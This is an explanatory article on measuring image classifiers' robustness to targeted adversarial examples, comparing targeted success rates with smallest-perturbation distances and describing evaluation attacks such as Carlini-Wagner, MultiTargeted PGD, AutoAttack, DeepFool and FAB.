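# Measuring robustness to targeted adversarial examples: success rates and smallest perturbations

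## What is a targeted adversarial example, and which two quantities measure resistance to it?

A targeted adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. In the standard case, someone alters the colour values in a photograph of a bus by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly labels the altered version "ostrich". If the attacker would accept any wrong label, the attack is untargeted.

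Researchers measure a model's resistance to such attacks in two ways. They can limit the size of the change and measure the success rate, which is how often the attacker gets the chosen answer. Or they can drop the limit and measure the distance, which is how large a change the attacker needs, usually averaged over many inputs.

The search for a nearby image with a chosen label dates from December 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a label l and looked for the smallest perturbation that made a network classify the image as l while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. In one set of demonstrations, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The paper coined the name "adversarial examples" and also used the distance measure, reporting the average size of the perturbations. Attacks on learned classifiers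 are older, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2004.

A year after the first paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarised that paper's findings. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell some altered images from the originals by eye. Several networks with different designs or training data often misclassified the same altered image. Softmax regression, a much simpler model with no hidden layers, was also vulnerable.

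### Classifiers, logits and perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. For a colour image, the list holds three numbers per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

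The gradient of a logit with respect to the input gives how fast the logit rises as each input entry increases. An attacker can use it to decide whether to increase or decrease each entry.

The perturbation is the difference between the changed input x′ and the original x, and its size depends on the norm. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single entry. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the customary budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. The L-infinity budget lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such limits assume, as Carlini and colleagues spell out, that a small enough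 change leaves the input's true class the same, so a change in the model's answer is an error.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) defines the attacker's goal by comparing class scores. An untargeted attack succeeds when any other class scores higher than the original class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the target class t scores higher than every other class. Which goal matters depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

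What the attacker knows also matters. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without access can often train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but withstanding a less informed attacker does not guarantee withstanding a white-box one.

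### The two quantities

Carlini and colleagues define both measures formally. Write f(x′) for the class the model assigns to x′, D(x, x′) for the distance between the two inputs, and E for the average over inputs x with correct labels y. The first measure is the worst-case loss within a budget:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

The loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse. For each input, the formula takes the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and then averages these losses over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error, and robust accuracy is the remaining share.

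The formula compares the model's answer with the correct label, so it describes an untargeted attack. The targeted version replaces the loss with a score that is 1 when f(x′) = t and 0 otherwise. The average score is the targeted success rate that a perfect attacker would reach at budget ε.

The second measure is the expected smallest distance to a success:

E [ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ in the set A

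The set A contains every input that would satisfy the attacker. For an untargeted attack, these are all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and for a targeted attack, all x′ with f(x′) = t. Carlini and colleagues allow the median in place of the mean. Other authors call the distance inside the brackets "minimum adversarial distortion" or "robustness radius", among other names.

Both measures depend on d, the size of the minimal perturbation for each input. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on an input if and only if d is at most ε, so the success rate at ε is the share of such inputs. Scionis and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share whose d is larger than ε. Measuring the success rate as ε rises from zero gives the full distribution of d, which the average d summarizes in one number.

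Researchers need a convention for inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong class does not need to change the input in the other 20% of cases. Many papers count only inputs that the model originally classifies correctly, but Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. Some authors ignore the correct label and check only whether the model's answer differs from its answer on the original input.

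### An example with three classes

Take a model whose input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and whose classes are A, B and C. Its logits are:

- A = 2
- B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3
- C = −x₁

At the input (0, 0), the logits for A, B and C are 2, −3 and 0, so the model outputs A. C has the second-highest logit and B has the lowest.

An attacker whose target is B has to raise B's logit by 5, from −3 to 2. The gradient of B's logit is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a step in that direction raises the logit by 5 per unit of L2 distance. No other direction raises it faster. A step of one unit is therefore enough, and it moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where B = 1.8 + 3.2 − 3 = 2. C's logit has dropped to −0.6 at that point, which is below B's.

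For target C the gap is only 2, but C's gradient is (−1, 0), which has length 1. The logit therefore rises by 1 per unit moved, and the attacker has to move 2 units, to (−2, 0).

The two largest logits are tied at these points, so the attacker must go slightly further. Real attacks do this too. For example, the untargeted attack DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) lengthens its final perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

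With L-infinity distance, the attacker may move both entries by the full amount. Moving each of them up by s raises B's logit by 7s, so reaching B requires s = 5/7, about 0.71. C depends only on x₁, so reaching it still requires 2.

| Target class | Logit at (0, 0) | Gap to A | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −3 | 5 | 1 | 5/7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With an L2 budget of 1.2, the attack on target B succeeds and the attack on target C fails, so the targeted success rate is 50%. The untargeted attack also succeeds, because reaching B is enough, so the untargeted success rate is 100%.

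Class C starts with the higher logit but is twice as far away in L2 distance. The runner-up class need not be the nearest, because distance depends on both the size of the logit gap and how fast an attacker can close it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find the nearest class of a linear classifier by dividing each class's logit gap by the rate at which an attacker can close it.

The untargeted distance here is 1, the smaller of the two targeted distances. For every classifier, the untargeted distance equals the smallest targeted distance, because an untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns the perturbed input to any class other than the original. The minimal perturbation for any particular target is therefore at least as large as the untargeted one.

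### Why both numbers are estimates

The example has exact answers because its logits are linear functions of the input, unlike those of a deep network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Each pattern of on and off units gives the network a different linear formula, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit. An exact method has to rule out adversarial examples for every pattern that occurs within the budget.

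Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and settled for an approximation. Later theory showed that checking whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Approximation can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all entries, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum unless P = NP. Here n is the number of neurons, and P = NP is the unproven and widely doubted proposition that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

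These are statements about the worst case. Exact methods work on some networks but remain slow. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to determine the untargeted L-infinity distance for 1,000 images, to a precision of 0.001, on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Within the time limit, a standard exact solver finished 160 images and the paper's improved method finished 185. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 report on the annual contest for such tools, states that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

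So in practice researchers estimate both quantities by running attacks, and these estimates can make the model look more robust than it is, but never less. If an attack reaches the target class with a perturbation of size 1.4, the true minimum is at most 1.4 and may be much smaller. Similarly, an actual attack's success rate at a given budget is at most what a perfect attacker would achieve.

Proofs give a lower bound on the minimum distance by showing that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Carlini and Wagner judged this approach sound but much harder to carry out. On small networks, the fast method of Weng and colleagues gave proven distances two to three times smaller than the exact minimum. An adversarial example needs no separate proof, so when two tools in the verification contest disagree, the organisers believe the one that reports an adversarial example if it can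 produce a valid one, and the other tool if it can't.

The untargeted minimum distance is the smallest of the targeted minima, but the distances that attacks find are estimates and may not follow this rule. Carlini and colleagues observe that running a targeted attack toward each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack, although the untargeted goal is easier in theory. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's score for the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its score for another class, and the two searches can end at different inputs.

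Scionis and colleagues use this by adding runs that aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. They accept any misclassification that results, so the goal stays untargeted even though the search has a target. These runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the three-class example, an attacker who aimed only at the runner-up would report a distance of 2, twice the true untargeted distance.

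## What does a targeted success rate show, and how much depends on the target class?

To measure a targeted success rate, a researcher takes a set of inputs, gives each one a target class t other than its correct class, and runs an attack that may change the input by at most ε. The rate is:

(number of inputs for which the attack finds an x′ with f(x′) = t and D(x, x′) ≤ ε) ÷ (number of inputs attacked)

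If an attack makes the model predict the target class on 380 of 1,000 images, the targeted success rate is 38%. The rate for the same model can be very different if the researcher attacks other images, changes the perturbation budget or chooses the targets differently.

### What counts as a success

Even with random targets, including images that the model already misclassifies inflates an attack's success rate. When a ten-class model misclassifies 20% of images, its wrong answer matches the target one time in nine, so the attack scores about 2% before it changes any pixels. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they simply used the first 1,000 test images.

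Carlini and Wagner also set no limit on the size of the perturbation, and counted an attack as a success whenever it produced the target label. Under that rule any competent attack should reach 100%, since it could replace the whole picture with one from the target class. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report distances for attacks without a limit. They accept a success rate if the researcher states a threshold and counts every larger perturbation as a failure. Carlini and Wagner's 100% rates are evidence that their attack works, but the models' robustness has to be judged from the distances.

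A smaller issue is that ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most attacks search over continuous values and round at the end. Rounding can undo an attack that relies on very small changes, so Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding.

After a targeted attack, the model may give the correct label, the target label or some other label. The targeted success rate is the share of images given the target label, while accuracy under the same attack is the share given the correct label, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. Papers do not always report the one a reader expects. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed adding blocks to a network to filter noise out of its internal representations, and combined this with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.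 Its ImageNet tests gave each image a random target but measured accuracy, so any wrong label counted as an error, whether or not it was the target. With an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 256-level colour scale, the network kept 55.7% accuracy against a 10-step attack and 42.6% against a 2,000-step attack.

The other 57.4% of images after 2,000 steps include those that reached the target, those that ended in a third class and those the network gets wrong without any attack, so the targeted success rate can't be calculated from that figure. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later measured a rate of 38.0% on the published network, using their own attack on the first 1,000 test images.

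### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images only estimates the rate over all images of that kind. If the true rate is p and the researcher draws n images at random, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of p. At a rate of 50%, this margin is about ±10 percentage points for 100 images, ±3 for 1,000, and ±1 for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

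The formula becomes unreliable when there are only a few successes. An attack that never reaches its target in 1,000 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Adding targets also improves precision less than adding images, because attempts on the same image tend to succeed or fail together. Ten targets on each of 100 images therefore give a less precise estimate than one target on each of 1,000 images, although both make 1,000 attempts.

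None of this accounts for the quality of the attack. If the attack is weak, more images only make the wrong figure more precise.

### Choosing the target

Carlini and Wagner described three ways to pick the target. In the average case, the researcher draws it at random from the incorrect classes. In the other two, the researcher attacks every incorrect class and reports either the easiest one (the best case for the attacker) or the hardest (the worst case). Trying all 999 incorrect classes of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so for that dataset they proposed trying 100 random targets instead, which can miss both the easiest class and the hardest.

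Another common choice is the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. Researchers can identify it without a search and use it as a stand-in for the hardest target, although it is not always the hardest. In the three-class example above, class B had the lowest logit but was the nearer of the two targets.

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's 2016 results for undefended networks. The distances are for their L2 attack, which reached every target. The success rates are for the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one step and changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner tried different step sizes and counted a success if any of them worked. For ImageNet (Inception v3), the "easiest" column shows untargeted attacks and the "hardest" column shows attacks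 targeting the least likely class.

| Dataset | Measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mean L2 distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean L2 distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | Mean L2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | One-step success rate | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step success rate | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | One-step success rate | 100% | 2% | 0% |

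On ImageNet, the least likely class was about seven times as far away as the nearest wrong class. The hardest target was three times as far as the easiest on CIFAR-10 and about twice as far on MNIST. Having more classes probably widens the range, because there are more chances that one is very near and another very far. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten and their ranges differ.

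On MNIST, the one-step attack's success rate fell from 100% to 42% to 0% when only the choice of target changed. The 0% was due to the attack rather than the network, because adversarial examples for the hardest targets did exist. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack found one for every image, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the one-step method that takes many small steps also succeeded on every image, with an average of 0.26.

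### The same defence scored both ways

An ideal attack's targeted success rate can never exceed its untargeted rate at the same budget, because the target class is never closer to an image than the nearest wrong class. The targeted rate can also be much lower. For example, if a model has 1,000 classes and exactly one wrong class lies within the budget for each image, an untargeted attack always succeeds, so robust accuracy is zero. An attack with a random target succeeds only when the target is that one class, which has a probability of 1 in 999. Reporting only the targeted rate could make a model with zero robust accuracy appear to resist 99.9% of attacks.

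A convention guards against this. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers mostly run targeted tests when proposing attacks and untargeted tests when proposing defences. In both cases, researchers choose the test that is harder for their own method to pass. ImageNet was a partial exception. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence but used random targets, which they described as the common protocol for that dataset.

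Qin and colleagues scored several ImageNet defences both ways. Their own method, local linearization, adds a training penalty to make the loss nearly linear around each training image. They compared it with plain adversarial training and feature denoising. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, they trained all the networks themselves. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, they used published networks for the two older methods.

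| Defence | Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearization | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
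| Local linearization | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, the untargeted attack lowered the denoising network's accuracy by 30.8 percentage points, causing errors on about 44% of the images it had classified correctly. The attack with random targets produced the target class on 0.4% of images, so the network looks almost invulnerable if judged by the targeted success rate alone.

The targeted rates at this budget are also too close to rank the three defences, since 0.4% and 0.5% of 1,000 test images are four and five images. In the untargeted test, local linearization is about eight points ahead of feature denoising, well outside the sampling error. At 16/255, the targeted rates span almost six points, while the untargeted accuracies are all between 6% and 8%, too close to distinguish with 1,000 images. Either test can rank models only at budgets where some attacks succeed and others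 fail.

Qin and colleagues considered the targeted rate especially important at 16/255, but they also doubted that this budget was sensible. They saw what seemed to be parts of other objects laid over the original in the attacked images. A person would notice such a change, so it becomes hard to defend the usual assumption that the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

### When one error matters more than another

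All errors count equally toward the untargeted success rate, so an attack that changes the prediction from one terrier breed to another is a full success. Choosing targets at random avoids most of these confusions between similar classes, but not all. ImageNet has about 120 dog breed classes, so a random wrong target for a picture of a dog is another breed about 12% of the time.

In many applications, the damage depends on which error occurs. Luo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, give the example of a car that reads road signs. If it mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign, it stops unnecessarily, but the reverse mistake may cause a crash. Similarly, a patient would usually much prefer a false alarm to a missed diagnosis of a deadly disease.

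Luo and colleagues score every pair of source class and target class separately. For n classes there are n(n − 1) pairs, so CIFAR-10 has 90, and the German road sign dataset they also used, with 43 classes, has 1,806. The score for a pair is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, so an image that ends up in a third class also counts against the model. They then average the scores, weighting each pair according to its cost, or report the lowest score.

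The weights can change which model looks better. Suppose model 1 classifies 90% of stop signs correctly when the attacker aims for "yield", and 40% of yield signs correctly when the attacker aims for "stop". For model 2, the figures are 70% and 90%. With equal weights, model 2 scores 80% and model 1 scores 65%. If the dangerous confusion, reading "stop" as "yield", has a weight of 0.9 and the harmless reverse has 0.1, model 1 scores 85% and model 2 scores 72%. There is no standard set of weights for a general benchmark, so targeted tests are most useful where the designers know which confusions they most want to prevent.

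### Why aiming at each class finds more errors

Aiming at particular classes can help even a researcher who cares only whether the model errs. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) explain why in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. They start from projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used fixed-budget attack. PGD begins at a random point within the budget and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises some loss. If a step exceeds the budget, PGD moves the point back to the nearest one within it.

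A common loss is the margin, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The model makes an error exactly when the margin is above zero. But the wrong class with the highest logit may be one that the attacker can't make the model predict.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a single input entry and three classes. To put numbers on it, let the attacker change the entry by any δ between −1 and 1, and let the logits be:

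- Correct class = 0
- Class 1 = −1 + 0.8δ
- Class 2 = −1 − 1.2δ

At δ = −1, class 2 reaches 0.2 and the model errs. Class 1 never gets above −0.2. But if PGD starts at a positive δ, class 1 is the leading wrong class and the margin increases with δ, so the search moves to δ = 1 and stops there without finding an error. Half of all random starts end this way, so two random starts find the error only 75% of the time.

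Their alternative, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class t, increasing the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class. In the example, the search for class 2 moves left from any starting point and always finds the error. Although each run has a target, the score is untargeted, because the model has made an error as soon as the logit of t exceeds that of the correct class, even if a third class has a higher logit still.

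They proved that this works for every model whose logits are linear functions of the input, as long as the allowed region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Each logit difference then rises in one fixed direction, so a search can't get stuck before reaching the maximum. With C classes, C − 1 searches, one for each wrong class, will find an error if one exists. The margin lacks this property because it depends on the wrong class with the highest logit, which can change with the input, so it can have several peaks.

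They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and ran ordinary PGD from two starting points on each. Where an error was possible, PGD found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss errors on well-defended models.

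Deep networks are not linear, so the advantage has to be measured in experiments. On a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255 and an equal number of gradient computations, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 44.51% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. These are small gains over an ordinary PGD attack that the team had tuned carefully.

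Qin and colleagues found larger gaps. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 55.26% accuracy under an untargeted attack and 49.79% under a multi-targeted attack, which aims at every class. Their local linearization network went from 54.95% to 52.81%, and TRADES from 51.65% to 50.53%. The adversarially trained network was thus the most accurate of the three under the untargeted attack and the least accurate under the multi-targeted one. Some of the drop may come from the extra computation used to search for every class.

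Gowal and colleagues also tested Xie and colleagues' ImageNet networks, with and without feature denoising, at 16/255. The version with denoising blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. They suggest that denoising reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach, which helps against random targets and makes ordinary PGD fail more often, but does not stop an attacker who tries every class. They add that their result does not necessarily contradict the original paper, which used random targets.

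MultiTargeted is not always stronger than ordinary PGD. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 88.21% under PGD and 88.43% under MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear around its test images, and a search can get stuck whatever its target, so more random starts were a better use of the computation. Looping over every label can also take too long. Qin and colleagues left the full multi-targeted attack out of their ImageNet results because 1,000 labels could take several days on 50 graphics processors.

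Aiming at classes one by one has since become part of the standard test for untargeted robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It has no target and raises the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
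- Targeted APGD is the same search aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that works, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 altered images and looks only at the model's scores.

Eighteen of the twenty runs have a target, although AutoAttack reports robust accuracy and accepts any error. The loss for targeted APGD is:

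−(z_y − z_t) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_t is the logit of the target, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The loss rises as z_t increases relative to z_y. The division makes the loss independent of scale, so multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the model's answers nor the loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the same scaling can make the gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

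By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss was reliable by itself, and that switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss within one run lowered robust accuracy by about one more percentage point on average.

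### The dispute over which attack is stronger

Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of most of their paper. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, sides with Kurakin and colleagues, whose 2018 report on an attack and defence competition found targeted attacks much weaker.

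Most of the conflict comes from two meanings of "strong". Carlini and Wagner compare what attackers can do, and an attacker who can force any chosen answer can do more than one who can only force a mistake. Lindqvist compares how far each attack lowers accuracy, and an attacker who accepts any mistake can lower it more easily. Both statements are true of ideal attacks. The results of Gowal and colleagues instead concern what a search should aim at when any error will do.

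Some of Lindqvist's numbers are nevertheless hard to accept as a comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. Her undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had 84.3% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack lowered it to 8.5% without a target, but only to 84.0% with random targets. On a similar undefended network, Carlini and Wagner had reached every random target at an average L2 distance of 0.33, which means the network classified none of the attacked images correctly. When Lindqvist set the attack to produce more confident errors, accuracy rose to 85.7%, which is higher than with no attack. An attack that either reaches a wrong label or returns the original image can't raise accuracy, so the targeted runs were probably set up incorrectly.

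Her PGD results are more plausible and match what ideal attacks would do. With a budget of 8 on the 255-step colour scale, the untargeted attack left 10.9% accuracy and the attack with random targets left 44.9%.

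## How do researchers find the smallest perturbation that works?

To measure distances, researchers use minimum-norm attacks, which have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output the target class. Carlini and Wagner write the problem like this:

minimise D(x, x + δ)

subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

The second condition keeps the result a valid image and is easy to satisfy. The first is harder because the classifier outputs a label, and a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves that label unchanged, so the label has no useful gradient.

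A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has an easier task because its main condition concerns only the size of the perturbation, so it can shrink the perturbation when a step goes too far. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a condition on the model's prediction has no such simple correction. Being able to move a point to the nearest input with label t would already solve the whole problem. The inputs with label t also form an irregular region, so a search can settle at a point on its edge that is closer to the original than its neighbours are, but not the closest overall.

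### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition on the label with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack does the same with a better one. It minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(z_other − z_t, 0)

The first term is the squared L2 distance. In the second term, z_t is the logit of the target class at x′ and z_other is the largest logit among the other classes. The penalty g is therefore the amount by which z_other exceeds z_t, and it falls to zero when z_t reaches z_other. An attacker who wants the model to make the error more confidently can require z_t to exceed z_other by some margin, but this makes the perturbation larger.

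The constant c sets the weight on closing the logit gap relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the three-class example above, class C starts 2 behind class A and gains 1 per unit moved. After a move of s units, the objective is s² + c(2 − s), until s reaches 2 and the penalty disappears. If c is below 4, the minimum is at s = c/2, so the search stops before it reaches class C. If c is 4 or more, the search stops at s = 2, the correct distance. For class B, the objective is s² + 5c(1 − s), and the smallest c that works is 0.4. The two targets therefore need values of c that differ by a factor of ten for the same model and input.

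A c that is too large does no harm in this example, but it does on a real network, because gradient descent first moves in whatever direction closes the logit gap fastest and can end up far from the original. When Carlini and Wagner tried a range of constants on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were farther from the originals.

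They therefore run a binary search on c for each image and target, raising c after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. The attack keeps the successful example closest to the original image. In their comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. Rony and colleagues later ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000, so a single value would not work for all images.

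### How much the penalty matters

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties and report that the best and worst differed by a factor of three in mean distance. For example, with the easiest target on MNIST and one way of keeping pixels valid, the logit gap gave a mean distance of 2.18, while a penalty for how far the target's probability falls short of 0.5 gave 6.52. Both penalties reached the target every time, so the difference was due entirely to the choice of penalty.

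Their figures don't support their claim that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was the worst of the seven penalties. With random targets, cross-entropy gave a mean distance of 4.35, about 25% more than the logit gap's 3.47, but it always reached the target. Three other penalties did so only 44% to 55% of the time.

They attribute the poor results to the target's probability, which hardly changes near the original image and then rises steeply. In one measurement, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the same path, so if the search uses the logit instead, one constant can work throughout.

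### Valid pixels, restarts and rounding

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. Clipping the values after each step also keeps them in range, but it can disturb optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots where the search gets stuck. With the logit-gap penalty and random targets, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective, so the attack performs about as well when clipping after each step replaces tanh.

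A single run of gradient descent can still end in a poor local solution, so the attack can restart from random points around the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Finally, it rounds the pixel values to the 256 allowed levels. If the rounding spoils the result, a further search changes one pixel value at a time to repair it. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed.

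### Why L-infinity needs a different penalty

Including the L-infinity distance directly in the objective works badly because the distance depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation. Suppose two entries are 0.500 and 0.499. Gradient descent on the distance reduces only the first, while the logit-gap term may increase the second. After one step the second entry may be the largest, and the next step reverses the change. The search oscillates without reducing both entries.

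Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · g(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

All the large entries now come down together. The threshold τ starts at 1. If a run ends with every entry below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise, it stops. The constant c starts very low and doubles after each failure. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the average L-infinity distance was 0.013, which takes about 41 reductions of τ to reach.

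Repeated runs take up most of the time in both versions. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, avoid the binary search by adjusting the penalty's weight and the perturbation in the same run. They describe this as a game in which one player changes the perturbation to lower the combined objective and the other raises the penalty's weight while the attack is still failing.

### Following the decision boundary

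Other attacks drop the penalty and work with the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes from one class to another. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, which turns each boundary into a flat plane, and steps to the nearest plane. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out the step as:

x_new = x_current + (|z_ℓ − z_y| ÷ ‖w‖₂²) · w

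Here y is the original class, ℓ is the class with the nearest plane, and w is the gradient of z_ℓ minus the gradient of z_y. On a linear model, one step lands exactly on the boundary. A deep network is only roughly linear, so DeepFool recomputes the planes at the new point and steps again until the label changes.

DeepFool is fast, but it computes each step from the current point without accounting for that point's distance from the original image. It also stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool, as published, has no targeted version.

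The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, uses the same flat planes but keeps pulling the search back towards the original:

1. Find the nearest plane from the current point.
2. Find the closest valid image on that plane to the current point, and the closest one to the original image.
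3. Move to a weighted average of the two, with a weight of at most 10% on the second, and go about 5% too far so as to cross the boundary.
4. If the label has changed, save the point if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original and carry on.

After the last round, FAB searches the straight line between its best result and the original input for a misclassified input closer to the original. These additions make FAB much stronger than DeepFool. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, each tested at five L2 budgets, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts.

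FAB uses the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. Its targeted version always steps towards the plane between the original class and one chosen class, so it needs only one gradient per step. But Croce and Hein count any wrong label as a success, so the distance the targeted version returns is untargeted.

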